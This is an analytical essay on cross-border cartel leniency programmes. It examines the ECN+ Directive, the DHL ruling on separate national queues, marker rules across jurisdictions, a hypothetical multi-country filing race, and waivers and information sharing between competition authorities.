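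The Directive permits other differences between countries. It sets no percentages for reduced fines, so a company that applies second can get a larger reduction in one country than in another. A company may apply in an official language of the NCA's country, or in another EU language if the NCA agrees, so a company racing to file in ten countries may need several translations. Germany accepts applications in English but may ask the applicant to supply a German version without delay.

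In 2024, the Commission thought it was too early to judge how the Directive was working in practice. It has since begun to revise Regulation 1/2003, the law that gave the NCAs their parallel powers. According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), it planned to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026. Any change in how cases are divided between the Commission and the NCAs could affect when companies need summary applications.

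### Many filings or one

The law firm Jones Day, in its *Antitrust Alert* (2012), welcomed the revised model but warned that, without harmonised EU legislation, companies might still need to file several applications. The ECN+ Directive provided that legislation but kept the system of separate applications. De Brauw (2019), another law firm, concluded that the Directive fell short of the one-stop shop companies wanted, calls for which had grown more insistent since the EU's Court of Justice held in the DHL case that an application to the Commission did not bind the Italian authority.

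Critics can point to Halden, which did what a leniency programme is supposed to encourage. It confessed early and reported a second product when it found one, but it lost immunity in two countries because of one missing form and one missing update. A single filing that counted everywhere would have prevented both mistakes. Companies must also decide within hours which countries a cartel affected, often before they have interviewed the managers who would know.

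The Directive removed most of the work of filing many times. The internal investigation, with its interviews and document searches, takes the most work, and the company now does it once, under the Commission's instructions. It sends the NCAs a short description that it has already written for the Commission. In the ten-country cartel, the company files one full application and ten short ones instead of eleven full ones, and it never has to complete the short ones if the Commission keeps the whole case.

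This seems right about the labour, at least for large cartels that the Commission pursues. It is less convincing about the risk, because a company that forgets to send a short form is as exposed as one that forgets to send a long one. The saving also shrinks when the Commission drops a case, since the company may then have to make full applications to several NCAs. In recent cases of this kind, the Commission has coordinated the national investigations, by agreement with the NCAs, to reduce the burden on applicants and make the outcomes more consistent.

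A company has no right to file summary applications if its cartel affected only two or three member states, or if it applies to national competition authorities (NCAs) without applying to the Commission. It can ask each NCA for a marker under Article 21, but each may refuse, and each that agrees sets its own deadline for the full evidence. The company may therefore have to prepare two or three complete applications in different languages within a few weeks, a burden that summary applications removed for larger cartels.

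## A court test: the DHL ruling on separate queues

Halden lost first place in Poland because its lawyers did not update one form. The DHL group lost first place in Italy in much the same way, and its challenge reached the EU's Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts. The Court ruled in Case C-428/14 nearly three years before the EU adopted the ECN+ Directive.

### Two filings, five weeks apart

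Freight forwarders arrange the transport of other companies' goods by air, sea or road. On 5 June 2007 DHL's parent company, Deutsche Post, asked the European Commission for a marker covering several infringements in international freight forwarding. It added to this application five times in June and once in September, according to the Commission's written submission to the Court, *Observations écrites* (2014). On 24 September the Commission granted DHL conditional immunity for all three kinds of transport.

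Meanwhile, on 12 July, DHL had filed a summary application in Italy. Its scope remained in dispute, and the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 20 January 2016* (2016) gives both versions. The Italian competition authority read the filing as a report about air and sea transport only. DHL said it had reported illegal conduct across the whole market and had given no examples from road transport only because it had not yet discovered any.

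Italy's authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (2011), later found that road forwarders had met through their trade association, Fedespedi, from March 2002 to autumn 2007 to agree price rises. It dated the end of DHL's participation to 4 July 2007, a month after DHL's application in Brussels and eight days before its filing in Italy. That makes DHL's explanation plausible, since lawyers who knew of the meetings would probably not have left them out, although DHL's own employees could have told the lawyers about them.

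Schenker, a forwarder owned by Deutsche Bahn, applied to the Commission for leniency after DHL did, but its application in Italy was more specific. Deutsche Bahn applied to the Commission about sea transport on 5 November and about road transport on 19 November. On 12 December it filed a summary application in Italy about road transport. Eight days later DHL gave the Commission information about road forwarding in Italy but did not update its Italian filing. A third forwarder, Agility, filed in Italy on 12 May 2008.

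In June 2008 the Commission decided to pursue only air transport and left sea and road transport to the national authorities. On 23 June DHL expressly extended its Italian application to cover road transport. It said the extension only supplemented its July 2007 filing by revealing a new form of the conduct it had already reported.

### What the gap cost

The Italian authority opened its case in November 2009 and issued its decision on 15 June 2011. It applied the principle that an application to one authority does not count as an application to another. It determined the scope of each application from the infringement described, including the conduct, market, companies and period. It concluded that DHL had not applied for road transport until June 2008, after Schenker and Agility had both applied.

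| Company | Date of Italian application for road transport, as the authority saw it | Treatment | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schenker | 12 December 2007 | Immunity | None |
| Agility | 12 May 2008 | 50% reduction | €139,790 |
| DHL (two companies) | 23 June 2008 | 49% reduction | €6,841,211 |
| Sittam | 15 February 2010 | 10% reduction | €3,215,742 |

The Italian decision shows that the authority reduced the fines on DHL and Agility by 49% and 50%, although the Court's judgment describes them as reduced "to" those percentages of the initial amounts. DHL therefore paid 51% of its initial fine. Had it been first, it would have paid nothing, so the gap in its filing cost it about €6.8 million.

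Schenker had more at stake. It had risked a fine of about €31 million before it was exempted, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Cartello spedizionieri, multa dell'Antitrust*. The Italian programme normally capped later applicants' reductions at 50%, so coming second would probably have cost Schenker at least €15 million.

Agility's fine was small partly because it was the first to admit that it had joined the cartel before November 2006. The authority could not otherwise have proved Agility's participation in those earlier years, so it left them out when calculating the fine.

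DHL also at first named only one of its two companies that had taken part, so the authority did not inspect the other, DHL Express. DHL later corrected this, and the authority still gave both companies the reduction. No rival could gain a place in the queue from that omission, whereas Schenker had already filed by the time DHL corrected the scope of its application.

### Three questions for the Court

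DHL asked the regional administrative court in Lazio to annul part of the decision, arguing that it should have had first place. The court refused because it considered the various leniency programmes, and the applications made under them, independent of one another. DHL appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, which put three questions to the Court of Justice. In substance, the questions and the answers of 20 January 2016 were:

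- **Do the European Competition Network's instruments, in particular its Model Leniency Programme, bind national competition authorities?** No.
- **Must a national authority read a summary application in the light of the company's application to the Commission, or contact the company or the Commission if the summary is narrower?** No. The two applications have no legal link, even if the summary accurately reflects the other application.
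- **May a national authority accept a summary application for immunity from a company that asked the Commission only for a reduced fine?** Yes.

DHL could have won on either of the last two. If the Italian authority had been required to read the July filing together with the Brussels application, which covered road freight, DHL would have had a strong claim to a place five months ahead of Schenker. And if only the immunity applicant in Brussels could file summary applications, Schenker's and Agility's filings would have been invalid, so DHL's addition of June 2008 would have been early enough.

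The Court reasoned that the Model Programme was not binding because the network is a forum for discussion and cooperation and has no power to make binding rules. It had already held in *Pfleiderer* that the programme did not bind national courts. DHL argued that the programme still bound competition authorities. The Court pointed out that a member state may designate a court as its competition authority, so on DHL's view the programme would have bound some countries' authorities and not others. DHL also argued that the authorities had formally undertaken to respect the principles in the Commission's notice on cooperation within the network. The Court replied that this undertaking did not change the legal status of the notice or the programme.

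The Court inferred from the autonomy of leniency programmes that the applications were autonomous too, even when they concerned the same cartel. EU law had no single system for receiving applications, and each member state decided how to treat those it received. Neither application was the "main" one, and requiring national authorities to check one against the other would have created a hierarchy between them. The company was therefore responsible for making the scope of each filing unambiguous and for telling the national authority if the cartel turned out to be wider.

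Advocate General Wathelet, who gave the Court an independent opinion before it ruled, had also found no legal connection between the two applications, as Mondaq's *No One Stop Shop for Leniency Applications* reports. He argued that requiring the authority to make enquiries would weaken the applicant's own duty to cooperate. He was also concerned that a company that fails to cooperate fully can distort the order of the queue at other applicants' expense.

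When the Court considered summary applications from companies seeking a reduced fine, it looked at the purpose of leniency, which is to encourage confessions, "not to limit their number". A company that is second to report a cartel to the Commission may be the first to report it to a national authority. If the Commission then does not pursue that part of the case, the national authority may grant the company full immunity, as happened with Schenker.

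The Court left the Council of State, to which the case returned, to decide what DHL's July filing had covered. In one paragraph the Court describes the filing as concerning road forwarding, but it also records that DHL and the authority disagreed about this.

### Would effective enforcement have favoured DHL?

DHL maintained that the principles of EU law required the Italian authority to take its Brussels application into account. The most useful of these for DHL is effectiveness, under which a member state may not make EU law impossible or excessively difficult to enforce. DHL could argue that authorities depend on confessions, and that companies confess more readily when they can predict the result. DHL went to the Commission first and received conditional immunity for road transport, but the Italian authority then fined it for road transport because it read a shorter form narrowly. A phone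 call to DHL's lawyers could have settled what the form covered. A company that foresees this outcome may decide not to confess anywhere.

The European Commission disagreed, although it had granted DHL immunity itself. It thought requiring precision was neither useless nor excessive, because a company reserves first place for a specific cartel and another company may be first to report a neighbouring one. It added that it did not routinely pass immunity applications to national authorities, so they would have had trouble comparing the two texts. DHL could have stated in July that its filing covered road, or at least asked the authority to confirm this.

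I think there is a stronger reply, which comes from the Court's point about encouraging confessions.

Effective enforcement depends on later applicants as well as the first. The Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato found Schenker's evidence decisive. Schenker named the companies and people who had attended the meetings, gave dates and places, and supplied minutes and circulars, which allowed the authority to plan its inspections. If DHL's July filing had already taken first place for road, Schenker would have had much less reason to provide this evidence. Under such a rule, a company could reserve first place for a whole industry with one broad description while it looked for the facts. It might hold that place for a long time, since DHL completed its Italian application on road only in July 2009, two years after its first filing.

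The Court is less convincing on the phone call. A company that has to answer an authority's questions is still cooperating, so the questions don't seem to weaken its duty to cooperate. The Commission accepted that special circumstances might sometimes oblige an authority to question an applicant, though it saw none here. The Court's answer includes no such exception. Wathelet's concern for other applicants is a reason not to let a company widen its filing after a rival has applied, but it is a weak reason not to ask a question on the day the filing arrives, before any rival has applied.

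Lawyers mostly drew practical lessons. Wolters Kluwer's *DHL Italy* stressed that applicants would have to prepare their filings carefully, while Steptoe's *Resolving the Leniency Equation* called the outcome highly predictable and used it to argue for a one-stop shop.

### The same facts under the ECN+ Directive

The Directive has superseded parts of the ruling. Its rules on summary applications bind the member states, unlike those of the Model Programme. A national authority must now accept a summary application even from a company that sought only a reduced fine from the Commission, so DHL's objection to Schenker's filing would no longer apply.

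The two applications are now also legally linked, because Article 22(6) lets a company keep the date of its summary only if they match. To apply this condition, an authority has to compare them, which no rule of EU law required in 2016. But the comparison does not fix a summary that is too narrow.

If DHL's reading of its July filing was right, both applications covered air, sea and road, and under the Directive a full application made within the Italian authority's deadline would have counted from 12 July 2007. If the authority's reading was right, the two applications did not match, and DHL could not have used the July date for road. The Directive would therefore not have settled the dispute over what the filing meant. It would have allowed the authority to ask DHL to clarify the products listed on the form, but would not have required it to.

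Updating the form promptly might not have been enough either. If DHL had told the Italian authority about road transport on 20 December 2007, the day it told the Commission, Schenker would still have been eight days ahead unless the update counted from July. The Directive does not settle whether it would, but the authority would have had good reason to refuse the earlier date. It must tell a company whether anyone has already applied about the same cartel, and on its own reading it would have told Schenker in December that nobody had. If a later update could displace Schenker, companies could not rely on such confirmations.

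DHL's best remaining argument would be that air, sea and road were one cartel, which it had already reported. The road agreement concerned transport to and from Italy, and the companies made it through an Italian trade association, so if it was a separate cartel, it may have affected no more than three member states. In that case, neither DHL nor Schenker would have had a right to file a summary application about it.

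So a company that left a gap in scope would probably still lose first place. DHL could have avoided the gap by naming road transport in the July filing, even without examples, since a summary application requires a description but no evidence. Such a filing looks like the broad reservation that the Court's reasoning discourages, but the Directive limits it by requiring the summary to match the company's application to the Commission. The Commission can set a deadline for the evidence and refuse immunity if the company does not produce it.

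## Filing practice: how companies order applications to many authorities

A company whose cartel covered twenty countries can lose first place in any of them, as DHL did in Italy. Its lawyers therefore try to contact the important authorities at almost the same time and give each one the same description of the cartel.

Outsiders cannot easily check how well companies manage this, because applications are confidential. Authorities publish little beyond totals. For example, *Cartels* (2025), a post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, reports nearly 250 applications in 12 years but does not describe how any company filed. Much of the other evidence comes from law firms, which have clients to advise and attract, and from business groups that want simpler rules. The broadest official comparison is the OECD's *Use of Markers in Leniency Programmes* (2014), which covers 56 jurisdictions.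 OECD staff worked from published guidance as it stood in July 2014, sometimes with translation software, and the authorities did not check the results.

### The first hours

Most companies that seek leniency in Washington have known about the cartel for only a week or so when they apply, according to a 2012 estimate by Hammond that the OECD cites. Their lawyers have to find out which product was involved, who took part and where, without alerting the other members.

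The current guidance from Britain's CMA, *Applications for leniency and no-action in cartel cases* (2025), tells companies to limit these early enquiries to what they need to decide whether to apply. It suggests reading employees' emails covertly, where the law allows, and not questioning anyone likely to warn a rival, such as a manager who used to work for one. More than once, CMA officers have made a surprise inspection and found signs that the company expected them, possibly because someone at the applicant had talked.

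The lawyers then list the countries where the cartel affected sales. Authorities differ on how close a link a cartel must have to their country. Murray and Tween (2014), lawyers at Baker & McKenzie, call for an international consensus on this in *10 Ways to Preserve the Lustre of Leniency*. They think a consensus would make it harder for a rival to exploit another company's confession by filing first somewhere else.

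Published guides are less help with the order of filing. The International Chamber of Commerce's manual for applicants, ICC (2022), covers more than forty jurisdictions in alphabetical order. A company can roughly rank countries by the expected cost of an hour's delay, which is the amount it would lose by coming second multiplied by the chance that a rival will file there in the next hour. If second place in the United States costs €120 million and the chance is 1% an hour, each hour's delay costs an expected €1.2 million. At the same chance, a country where second place costs €10 million has an hourly cost of €100,000. If all the filings take equally long to prepare, the company should start with the highest hourly cost and work down. Otherwise, a filing that takes ten minutes may belong ahead of one that has a higher hourly cost but takes a day.

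### How marker rules differ

In 2014 the OECD found that 43 of the 56 jurisdictions had markers and 11 did not, while it was unclear whether Estonia and Spain did. China and Russia had leniency programmes without markers, and Argentina, Belarus and Sri Lanka had no leniency programme. Some of these findings are out of date because the ECN+ Directive now requires markers in EU countries such as Denmark.

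Of the 43, 12 left the content of a marker request fairly open and 31 prescribed it. Nearly all of the 31 asked about the product, the kind of conduct and the other members. Nineteen also asked for a list of the other authorities the company had approached or would approach, so a company had to plan its other filings before requesting the marker. Thirteen asked for a justification or an account of how the application came about. South Africa, for example, made applicants justify their need for a marker, whereas Germany called its system "lean and automatic".

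In 19 of the 43 jurisdictions, a lawyer could at least learn whether a marker was available without naming the client, and in 22 they could not. Only 11 gave markers to later applicants. The time allowed to perfect a marker ranged from two weeks in Japan and Sweden to 90 days in Chile, and 25 jurisdictions set it case by case. A company that obtained markers in Japan and Chile on the same day might have to finish the Japanese application about eleven weeks before the Chilean one. The shortest deadline probably determines how quickly the company must investigate internally.

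| Country | Date of rule | What the company does first | Markers for later applicants | Time to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | July 2014 | Submits a form, before the authority has searched any premises | Yes, and their order affects the reduction | 2 weeks, or 1–2 months for complex cases and foreign applicants |
| Brazil | July 2014 | Describes the conduct and names the other members | Yes, according to the OECD | About 30 days, extendable |
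| Canada | July 2014 | Gives enough detail for the authority to check whether a marker is available | Yes, and their order affects the reduction | About 30 days, extendable on request |
| Australia | 2024 draft for first contact, 2014 for the rest | Calls or emails a hotline | No | 28 days, extendable |
| UK | October 2025 | Calls a dedicated line and gives the sector, dates and broad conduct | Yes, but order matters less than the value of the evidence | Agreed case by case |

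The Japanese, Brazilian and Canadian entries are old, and a company would have to check them before relying on them. Canada revised its programme in June 2024 to cover agreements on wages and hiring, according to A&O Shearman's *Global immunity and leniency activity sees little uptick in 2024*. In 2014 it was also unclear whether Brazil rewarded second applicants. Murray and Tween named it among the major jurisdictions that did not, but the OECD listed it as giving later applicants markers. Both may be right if a later marker only held a company's place in the queue in case the first applicant failed.

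Australia has made first contact easier. Under the older wording of its policy, a company had to speak to a particular official or his delegate, and a voicemail was not enough. In 2024, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) consulted on a draft that let a voicemail or email hold the company's place, although an official still had to confirm the marker. The resulting policy applies to applications from 18 December 2024 (ACCC, 2024).

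In the UK, a call or voicemail to the CMA reserves the company's place immediately. The lawyer need not name the client at first but must confirm that the client will apply if immunity is available. The CMA usually answers within one or two working days, and the company must then identify itself to get the marker. In rare cases, the company can hold a marker without giving its name for a short period while another authority confirms whether immunity is available there.

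### Six authorities in 21 hours

Tarrow, a hypothetical British maker of pump seals, has fixed prices around the world with its rival Osmund. On a Monday morning in June, a sales director tells Tarrow's lawyer about the price-fixing. He is sure of the details for Britain, Australia and the United States but vague about other countries. By 6 p.m. the board has decided to confess. The last column shows each fine Tarrow's lawyers expect if the company does not get immunity, and these fines total €300 million.

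| London time | Local time | Event | Tarrow's fine at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 18:00 | Mon 13:00, Washington | Tarrow emails the Antitrust Division, which confirms a marker two hours later | €120m |
| Mon 18:05 | Mon 18:05, London | Tarrow leaves a voicemail on the British leniency line | €25m |
| Mon 18:10 | Tue 03:10, Sydney | Tarrow emails the Australian hotline | €15m |
| Mon 22:00 | Mon 17:00, Washington | Osmund asks the Division for a marker and learns that none is available | – |
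| Tue 02:00 | Tue 10:00, Tokyo | Tarrow's Japanese lawyers submit the form | €20m |
| Tue 08:30 | Tue 09:30, Brussels | Tarrow requests a marker from the European Commission | €90m |
| Tue 13:00 | Tue 09:00, Brasília | Osmund requests a marker in Brazil and is first | – |
| Tue 15:00 | Tue 11:00, Brasília | Tarrow requests a marker in Brazil and is second | €30m |

Tarrow could not have spoken to all six authorities at once, because office hours in Tokyo end before those in Washington begin. Companies can email or leave voicemails instead, though the OECD notes that they may dislike reporting a cartel that way. Most of the delay comes from gathering the information that each authority wants. Tarrow could contact Washington, London and Sydney with what the director remembered. For Brussels, its lawyers spent the night working out territories and dates, and for Brazil they also had to find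 a local lawyer and translate the filing.

Osmund had been investigating only its American sales. Its lawyers realized from the refusal in Washington that somebody had confessed, and they checked overnight which other markets the cartel covered. By Tuesday lunchtime they were ready to file everywhere. They were too late in five places, but Tarrow had not yet filed in the sixth.

Holding back the American filing until all six were ready on Tuesday afternoon would have prevented the alarm, but Osmund would then have got the marker in Washington on Monday evening, and Tarrow would have risked €120 million to protect €30 million. Tarrow would have done better to hire a Brazilian lawyer on Monday. Offices in Brasília were open until 9 p.m. London time, so it could have filed there that evening if it had been willing to file with fewer facts.

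### Filing on thin facts

Some authorities encourage companies to file before they are certain. In a 2014 draft, the ACCC said that a company unsure whether it had taken part in a cartel should still ask for a marker. The UK requires only a "concrete basis" for suspicion and a genuine intention to admit to cartel activity. Hammond estimated in 2012 that a third of American applicants never perfected their markers, mostly because a fuller investigation showed they had done nothing illegal.

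When authorities ask for more information, a company has to interview more people, and each interview increases the risk of a leak. The American Bar Association complained in 2006 that the European Commission's draft rules made companies run a "pre-race obstacle course" that could take days or weeks. The CMA accepts that stricter authorities may make a company investigate further before it applies, but knows of no case where this caused a problem. That is somewhat reassuring, but the CMA would have no record of a company that gave up before calling.

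A company with few facts also finds it hard to choose a marker's scope, and is tempted to describe the cartel broadly so that no rival can claim what it left out. ICC advises companies to keep the same scope everywhere. According to Murray and Tween, a broad marker may expose the company in other countries, but companies may hesitate to ask for a narrow one until they hold a broad one elsewhere. The British authority wants the scope to be no wider than the applicant needs, though in complex cases it may allow a wider marker if the company justifies it. A company may therefore have to start with slightly different descriptions and align them as it learns more.

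### Skipping small countries

Tarrow also has small sales in Canada. Suppose the likely fine there is €3 million and, while the cartel is secret, the chance of a Canadian case is 5%. The expected fine is €150,000, and local lawyers and years of cooperation could easily cost that much. But Tarrow's confessions elsewhere will lead to inspections and eventually to published decisions. If these raise the chance of a Canadian case to 30%, the expected fine is €900,000, and filing is probably worthwhile. Tarrow should therefore base its decision on the chance of a case after it has confessed elsewhere, though that chance is harder to estimate.

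Murray and Tween describe "copy cat" investigations, which an authority opens after the main ones have ended. These investigations are one reason to file widely. Another is that Osmund may file wherever Tarrow has not.

However, with each extra filing a company admits wrongdoing to another authority, which may never open a case. If the UK keeps a marker without investigating, for example, the company must still preserve its evidence, keep track of witnesses who leave and keep the application confidential. The OECD sees a drawback for authorities too, because companies in a hurry may file in countries where they are not sure the cartel operated.

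### First in some queues only

Tarrow has first place in five countries and faces a fine of €30 million in Brazil. If nobody had confessed, and each authority had a one-in-five chance of discovering the cartel, its expected fines would have been €60 million, so it has gained by confessing. If it had lost the American queue instead of the Brazilian one, it would face €120 million. More generally, if Tarrow had the same chance *q* of losing each queue, and later applicants got no reduction, its expected fines would be €300 million × *q*. Confessing is better than joint silence only when *q* is below one in five. But Osmund might confess even if Tarrow stays silent, which raises the expected fines from silence and makes confessing worthwhile at a higher *q*.

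In the UK, only the first company to report a cartel that the authority was not yet investigating is guaranteed immunity from fines. According to Cooley's *First Mover Advantage*, that company also avoids exclusion from public contracts, and its cooperating staff are protected from prosecution and from disqualification as directors. A government supplier might care more about the contracts than about the fine.

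A company that is too late for immunity in one country can seek a reduced penalty there, if one is available, or contest the case. Murray and Tween suggest that contesting sometimes leads to a better result. They say that in the air cargo cartel, the European Commission acted against every airline that had applied for leniency and confessed, and no others. They also say that in the United States, airlines that settled early received heavy penalties, while those that held out for years received light ones. One cartel is little evidence for a general rule, and Murray and Tween both advise companies on such choices.

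Contesting the case in Brazil is harder for Tarrow than for a company that has confessed nowhere. Tarrow has to admit the cartel to five authorities and keep cooperating with them, so it can hardly deny the same meetings in Brazil. The OECD worried that companies in this position would withhold evidence where they had immunity, to limit their exposure elsewhere, though they could lose their immunity by doing so. The CMA reports no case in which an applicant's duties to a foreign authority prevented it from meeting its duties in the UK, or the reverse.

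## What authorities may tell each other: waivers, exchange and disclosure

Halden, the ship-coatings maker, has immunity from the European Commission but faces prosecution in the United States. To keep its immunity, it must tell the Commission everything it knows about the cartel. If the Commission could send Halden's statement to the US Antitrust Division, prosecutors there could use it against the company.

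The danger is greater still where a company can't get leniency at all. Suppose again that firms A and B each risk a fine of 100 in each of two countries, with a one-in-five chance of discovery in each, but that only the first country offers leniency. If both stay silent, each expects to pay 40, ignoring profits. If A confesses in the first country, it pays nothing there. If the first authority keeps the statement to itself, and the publicity raises the chance of a case in the second country to 30%, A expects to pay 30. But if the first authority passes the statement on, A pays 100. A therefore expects to gain by confessing only if it thinks the chance of a transfer is below one in seven.

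The International Competition Network (ICN), a forum of antitrust authorities, warns in its *Guidance on Enhancing Cross-Border Leniency Cooperation* (2020) that disclosure can lead to damages claims, to investigations in countries where the company has not applied, and to retaliation by other cartel members. Many authorities therefore refuse to reveal an applicant's identity or evidence to outsiders, including other antitrust authorities, unless the law requires it or the applicant agrees through a waiver.

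### Procedural and full waivers

A waiver comes from the applicant, in writing or orally, and covers one investigation and the authorities it names. It has no end date unless the applicant sets one. In 2014 the ICN published model forms, the *Leniency waiver templates and explanatory note* (2014), for two kinds:

- **Procedural waiver.** The authorities may discuss the steps of the investigation, such as when to carry out inspections. They may also tell each other who has applied and where the main evidence probably is, but they may not discuss what the applicant has told them about the cartel.
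- **Full waiver.** The authorities may also discuss the applicant's statements and evidence.

Even under a full waiver, authorities seldom send each other documents, and each usually gets them directly from the applicant. An authority that receives information from another normally protects it as it would its own confidential information, and an applicant that doubts this can add conditions to the waiver form.

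An applicant who grants a waiver stays protected against disclosure to anyone the waiver does not cover. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Model Waiver*, a form that it and the Justice Department use in civil cases but not for leniency, has the same limit. It lets them disclose a company's information to one foreign authority, and the company keeps its rights against disclosure to any third party.

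Norrin, which holds the marker in Washington, has a practical reason to agree to a waiver, because the two authorities may disagree about whether its manager should attend the cartel's next meeting. A procedural waiver would be enough for them to settle this, but the Division typically accepts only full waivers. The Division believes it needs no waiver to coordinate investigative steps if it does not reveal the applicant's identity or information, but it could hardly discuss Norrin's manager without identifying Norrin.

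Waivers can also save work. The ICN describes two authorities that arranged to hear an applicant's first account together by video conference. Authorities can also agree on the wording of a marker, which would help a company avoid the kind of gap in scope that made DHL lose its place in Italy. In another case, the Commission and an authority outside the EU compared the geographical reach of a cartel early on so that their cases would not overlap.

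Although a company is formally free to refuse a waiver, many authorities treat waivers as part of an applicant's duty to cooperate. They expect a full waiver for every authority to which the company has made a similar application, unless it has compelling reasons to refuse. A company that refuses without a good explanation may therefore put its leniency at risk.

Halden has a good explanation for not giving a full waiver. It has no leniency in Washington, so a full waiver would let the Commission tell the prosecutors preparing a case against Halden what it had confessed. The expectation also doesn't clearly apply to Halden, since it never became an applicant there.

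Norrin is competing with Vesk in Brussels for the first reduction band, and the Commission judges evidence by what it adds to the file. If the Division describes Norrin's evidence to the Commission before Norrin has submitted it there, Norrin might get less credit for it. It would be safer for Norrin's lawyers to submit the evidence in Brussels before they sign the waiver.

### What authorities can share without consent

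Confidentiality covers the applicant's identity and evidence, but authorities can often tell each other that an industry deserves attention. According to the ICN, they can share such general intelligence even when the company has given no waiver or has not applied in the other country, and it may lead the other authority to open an investigation or secure evidence.

This weakens the protection somewhat. If the first authority in the example tells the second only that it should look at A's industry, and this raises the chance of a case to 50%, A expects to pay 50, more than the 40 it expected to pay if it stayed silent. A strict rule on statements doesn't protect A from such a hint. But an authority that never warned its neighbours would leave their consumers paying cartel prices, and neighbours that are warned still have to find the evidence themselves.

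Some countries also have laws called information gateways, which let an authority send confidential information abroad without the source's consent. The ICN lists Australia, Canada, Germany and New Zealand. New Zealand's Commerce Commission can pass on information it obtained with its compulsory powers, and can search premises or interview witnesses for a foreign authority even if it has no case of its own. The foreign authority must have a suitable cooperation agreement with the Commission and accept conditions on how it stores and uses the information.

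Gateways mainly cover information from sources other than leniency applicants. Most authorities still need a waiver before they can share an applicant's own information. But a confession usually leads to inspections, and an authority with a gateway may be able to share what its inspectors find at the other companies. For example, if Tarrow's confession leads inspectors to Osmund's records of its meetings with Tarrow, those records might reach a country where Tarrow has not applied, although Tarrow's statement would not.

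Some treaties also let authorities exchange confidential information in certain circumstances without asking the source. Governments have increasingly signed these "second-generation" agreements, including Australia and the United States in 1999, the EU and Switzerland in 2013, Australia and Japan in 2015, and Canada and Japan in 2017. Lapenta notes that some agreements, including the Australia–Japan and EU–Switzerland ones, make special provision for leniency material because sharing it could discourage confessions. The EU–Switzerland agreement allows the authorities to exchange information from leniency applications only if the company consents in writing. The OECD's 2014 recommendation on cooperation leaves countries free to keep special rules for leniency information.

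Authorities can also use mutual legal assistance treaties, under which one country collects evidence for another. The conduct must be a crime in at least the requesting country, and sometimes in both, and an answer can take more than a year. Some domestic laws restrict sharing evidence more than any agreement does. American prosecutors investigate cartels through a grand jury, which meets in secret, and can share its material only in very limited circumstances that a federal court has authorised.

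### Inside the European network

Exchange is much easier within the European Competition Network (ECN). Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission and the national competition authorities (NCAs) send each other confidential information and use it as evidence. Without further rules, a company's leniency application in Spain could therefore be used as evidence against it in Greece.

Under the ECN+ Directive, one NCA may send a leniency statement to another only if the applicant consents, or if the applicant has also applied to the receiving authority about the same infringement and can no longer withdraw the information it gave there. In the tank-linings case, the Spanish authority could not send Halden's statement to Greece without consent until Halden had applied there and could no longer withdraw its information. After that, it could send the statement without consent, even though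 Halden was only second in the Greek queue.

The Commission's 2004 notice on cooperation in the network contains two more guarantees. NCAs tell the network about new cases so that the authorities can decide who should take them, but if a case began with a leniency application, no other authority may use that notification to start its own investigation. An authority can receive information from a leniency application without the applicant's consent if it promises in writing not to use it, or anything it learns afterwards, to punish the applicant or its employees.

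This protection is stronger than the arrangements outside Europe because it restricts how the receiving authority may use the information, as well as whether it may have it. It doesn't give the applicant immunity, though. A rival can still report conduct that, in an NCA's view, the applicant's own filing with that NCA doesn't cover, as Schenker did with road transport in Italy. The NCA can then act on the rival's evidence.

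### Ecuador and the Andean Community

A toilet-paper cartel in Latin America shows what can happen without such guarantees. Lapenta reports that, after leniency applications and exchanges of information between Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, authorities opened several investigations into its members across the region. The Andean Community, a trade bloc of Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, then imposed fines based on information that Ecuador had obtained from a leniency applicant.

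Under a 2005 law, the Andean Community's General Secretariat can investigate conduct in one member country that affects another. Colombia's competition authority had imposed heavy fines on several tissue paper producers, including the local companies of Kimberly-Clark and Familia. According to PYMNTS's *Ecuador reaches out in tissue paper cartel investigation*, Ecuador's authority then asked the Secretariat for support, arguing that the cartel had probably affected its market too.

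Kimberly-Clark had a leniency agreement with Ecuador's authority. Frade and Anitelle write that the authority did not have the company's consent to share its information. Kimberly-Clark argues that the authority declassified the documents on its own initiative and broke the agreement's confidentiality rules.

In a resolution of 28 May 2018, the Secretariat found that two Kimberly-Clark companies and two Familia companies had infringed the bloc's competition law (Comunidad Andina, 2022). In another resolution in November 2021, it fined the Kimberly-Clark companies $17.5 million and also fined the Familia companies. The Andean Court of Justice upheld both resolutions in final judgments on 19 September 2024, according to the Andean Community's *Ex officio Investigations* (2024). The Court accepted that the Secretariat had jurisdiction because the conduct started in Colombia and had real effects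 in Ecuador.

Kimberly-Clark could not have protected itself by also filing with the Secretariat, because the Secretariat had no leniency programme. Firm A in the example had the same problem, since its statement reached an authority that could not offer immunity. A body that verified compliance with an AI treaty could put companies in the same position if it received national regulators' files but had no rule on confessions.

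The Secretariat's officials defend parallel cases by arguing that national law and the bloc's law protect different interests, so both can apply to the same facts without punishing a company twice for one offence, and that the prospect of two penalties deters companies more. Both points may be right, but they leave the objection about leniency unresolved. A second penalty discourages companies from joining a cartel, but it also discourages them from confessing to one if the confession supplies the evidence. In a thesis on the 2018 decision, Vásquez observes that the decision punished companies that had already joined national leniency programmes, and sees a risk to those programmes.

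The bloc could have avoided the conflict by creating its own leniency programme, or by accepting Ecuador's documents on condition that it would not use them against the applicant. That condition would still have left the Secretariat free to punish Familia.

### Civil courts and prosecutors

Confessions made to antitrust authorities also interest a cartel's customers, who can use them to claim damages, and prosecutors, who can use them to charge managers.

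In the EU, the Damages Directive of 2014 bars national courts from ordering disclosure of leniency statements in damages cases. A claimant who suspects that a company has wrongly labelled a document as a leniency statement can ask the judge to check it, but the claimant may not see it. The ban does not cover evidence that exists independently of the leniency application, such as the minutes of a cartel meeting. In the RegioJet case of 2023, summarised on JD Supra, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order disclosure of evidence held by a competition authority if disclosure is necessary and proportionate to the claim.

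Elsewhere the protection is weaker or less certain. Lapenta describes Canadian law as unsettled. The Canadian authority's general policy is not to disclose an applicant's information, but it will disclose it if ordered to by a court.

The Damages Directive applies only to damages cases, so it left open what happens when a competition authority sends its files to a criminal prosecutor. The Court of Justice addressed this on 30 October 2025 in Case C-2/23, FL und KM Baugesellschaft. According to MLex's *Austria should limit access to whistleblower evidence via public prosecutor, ECJ rules* (2025), the dispute was between the construction group Strabag and Austria's public prosecutor.

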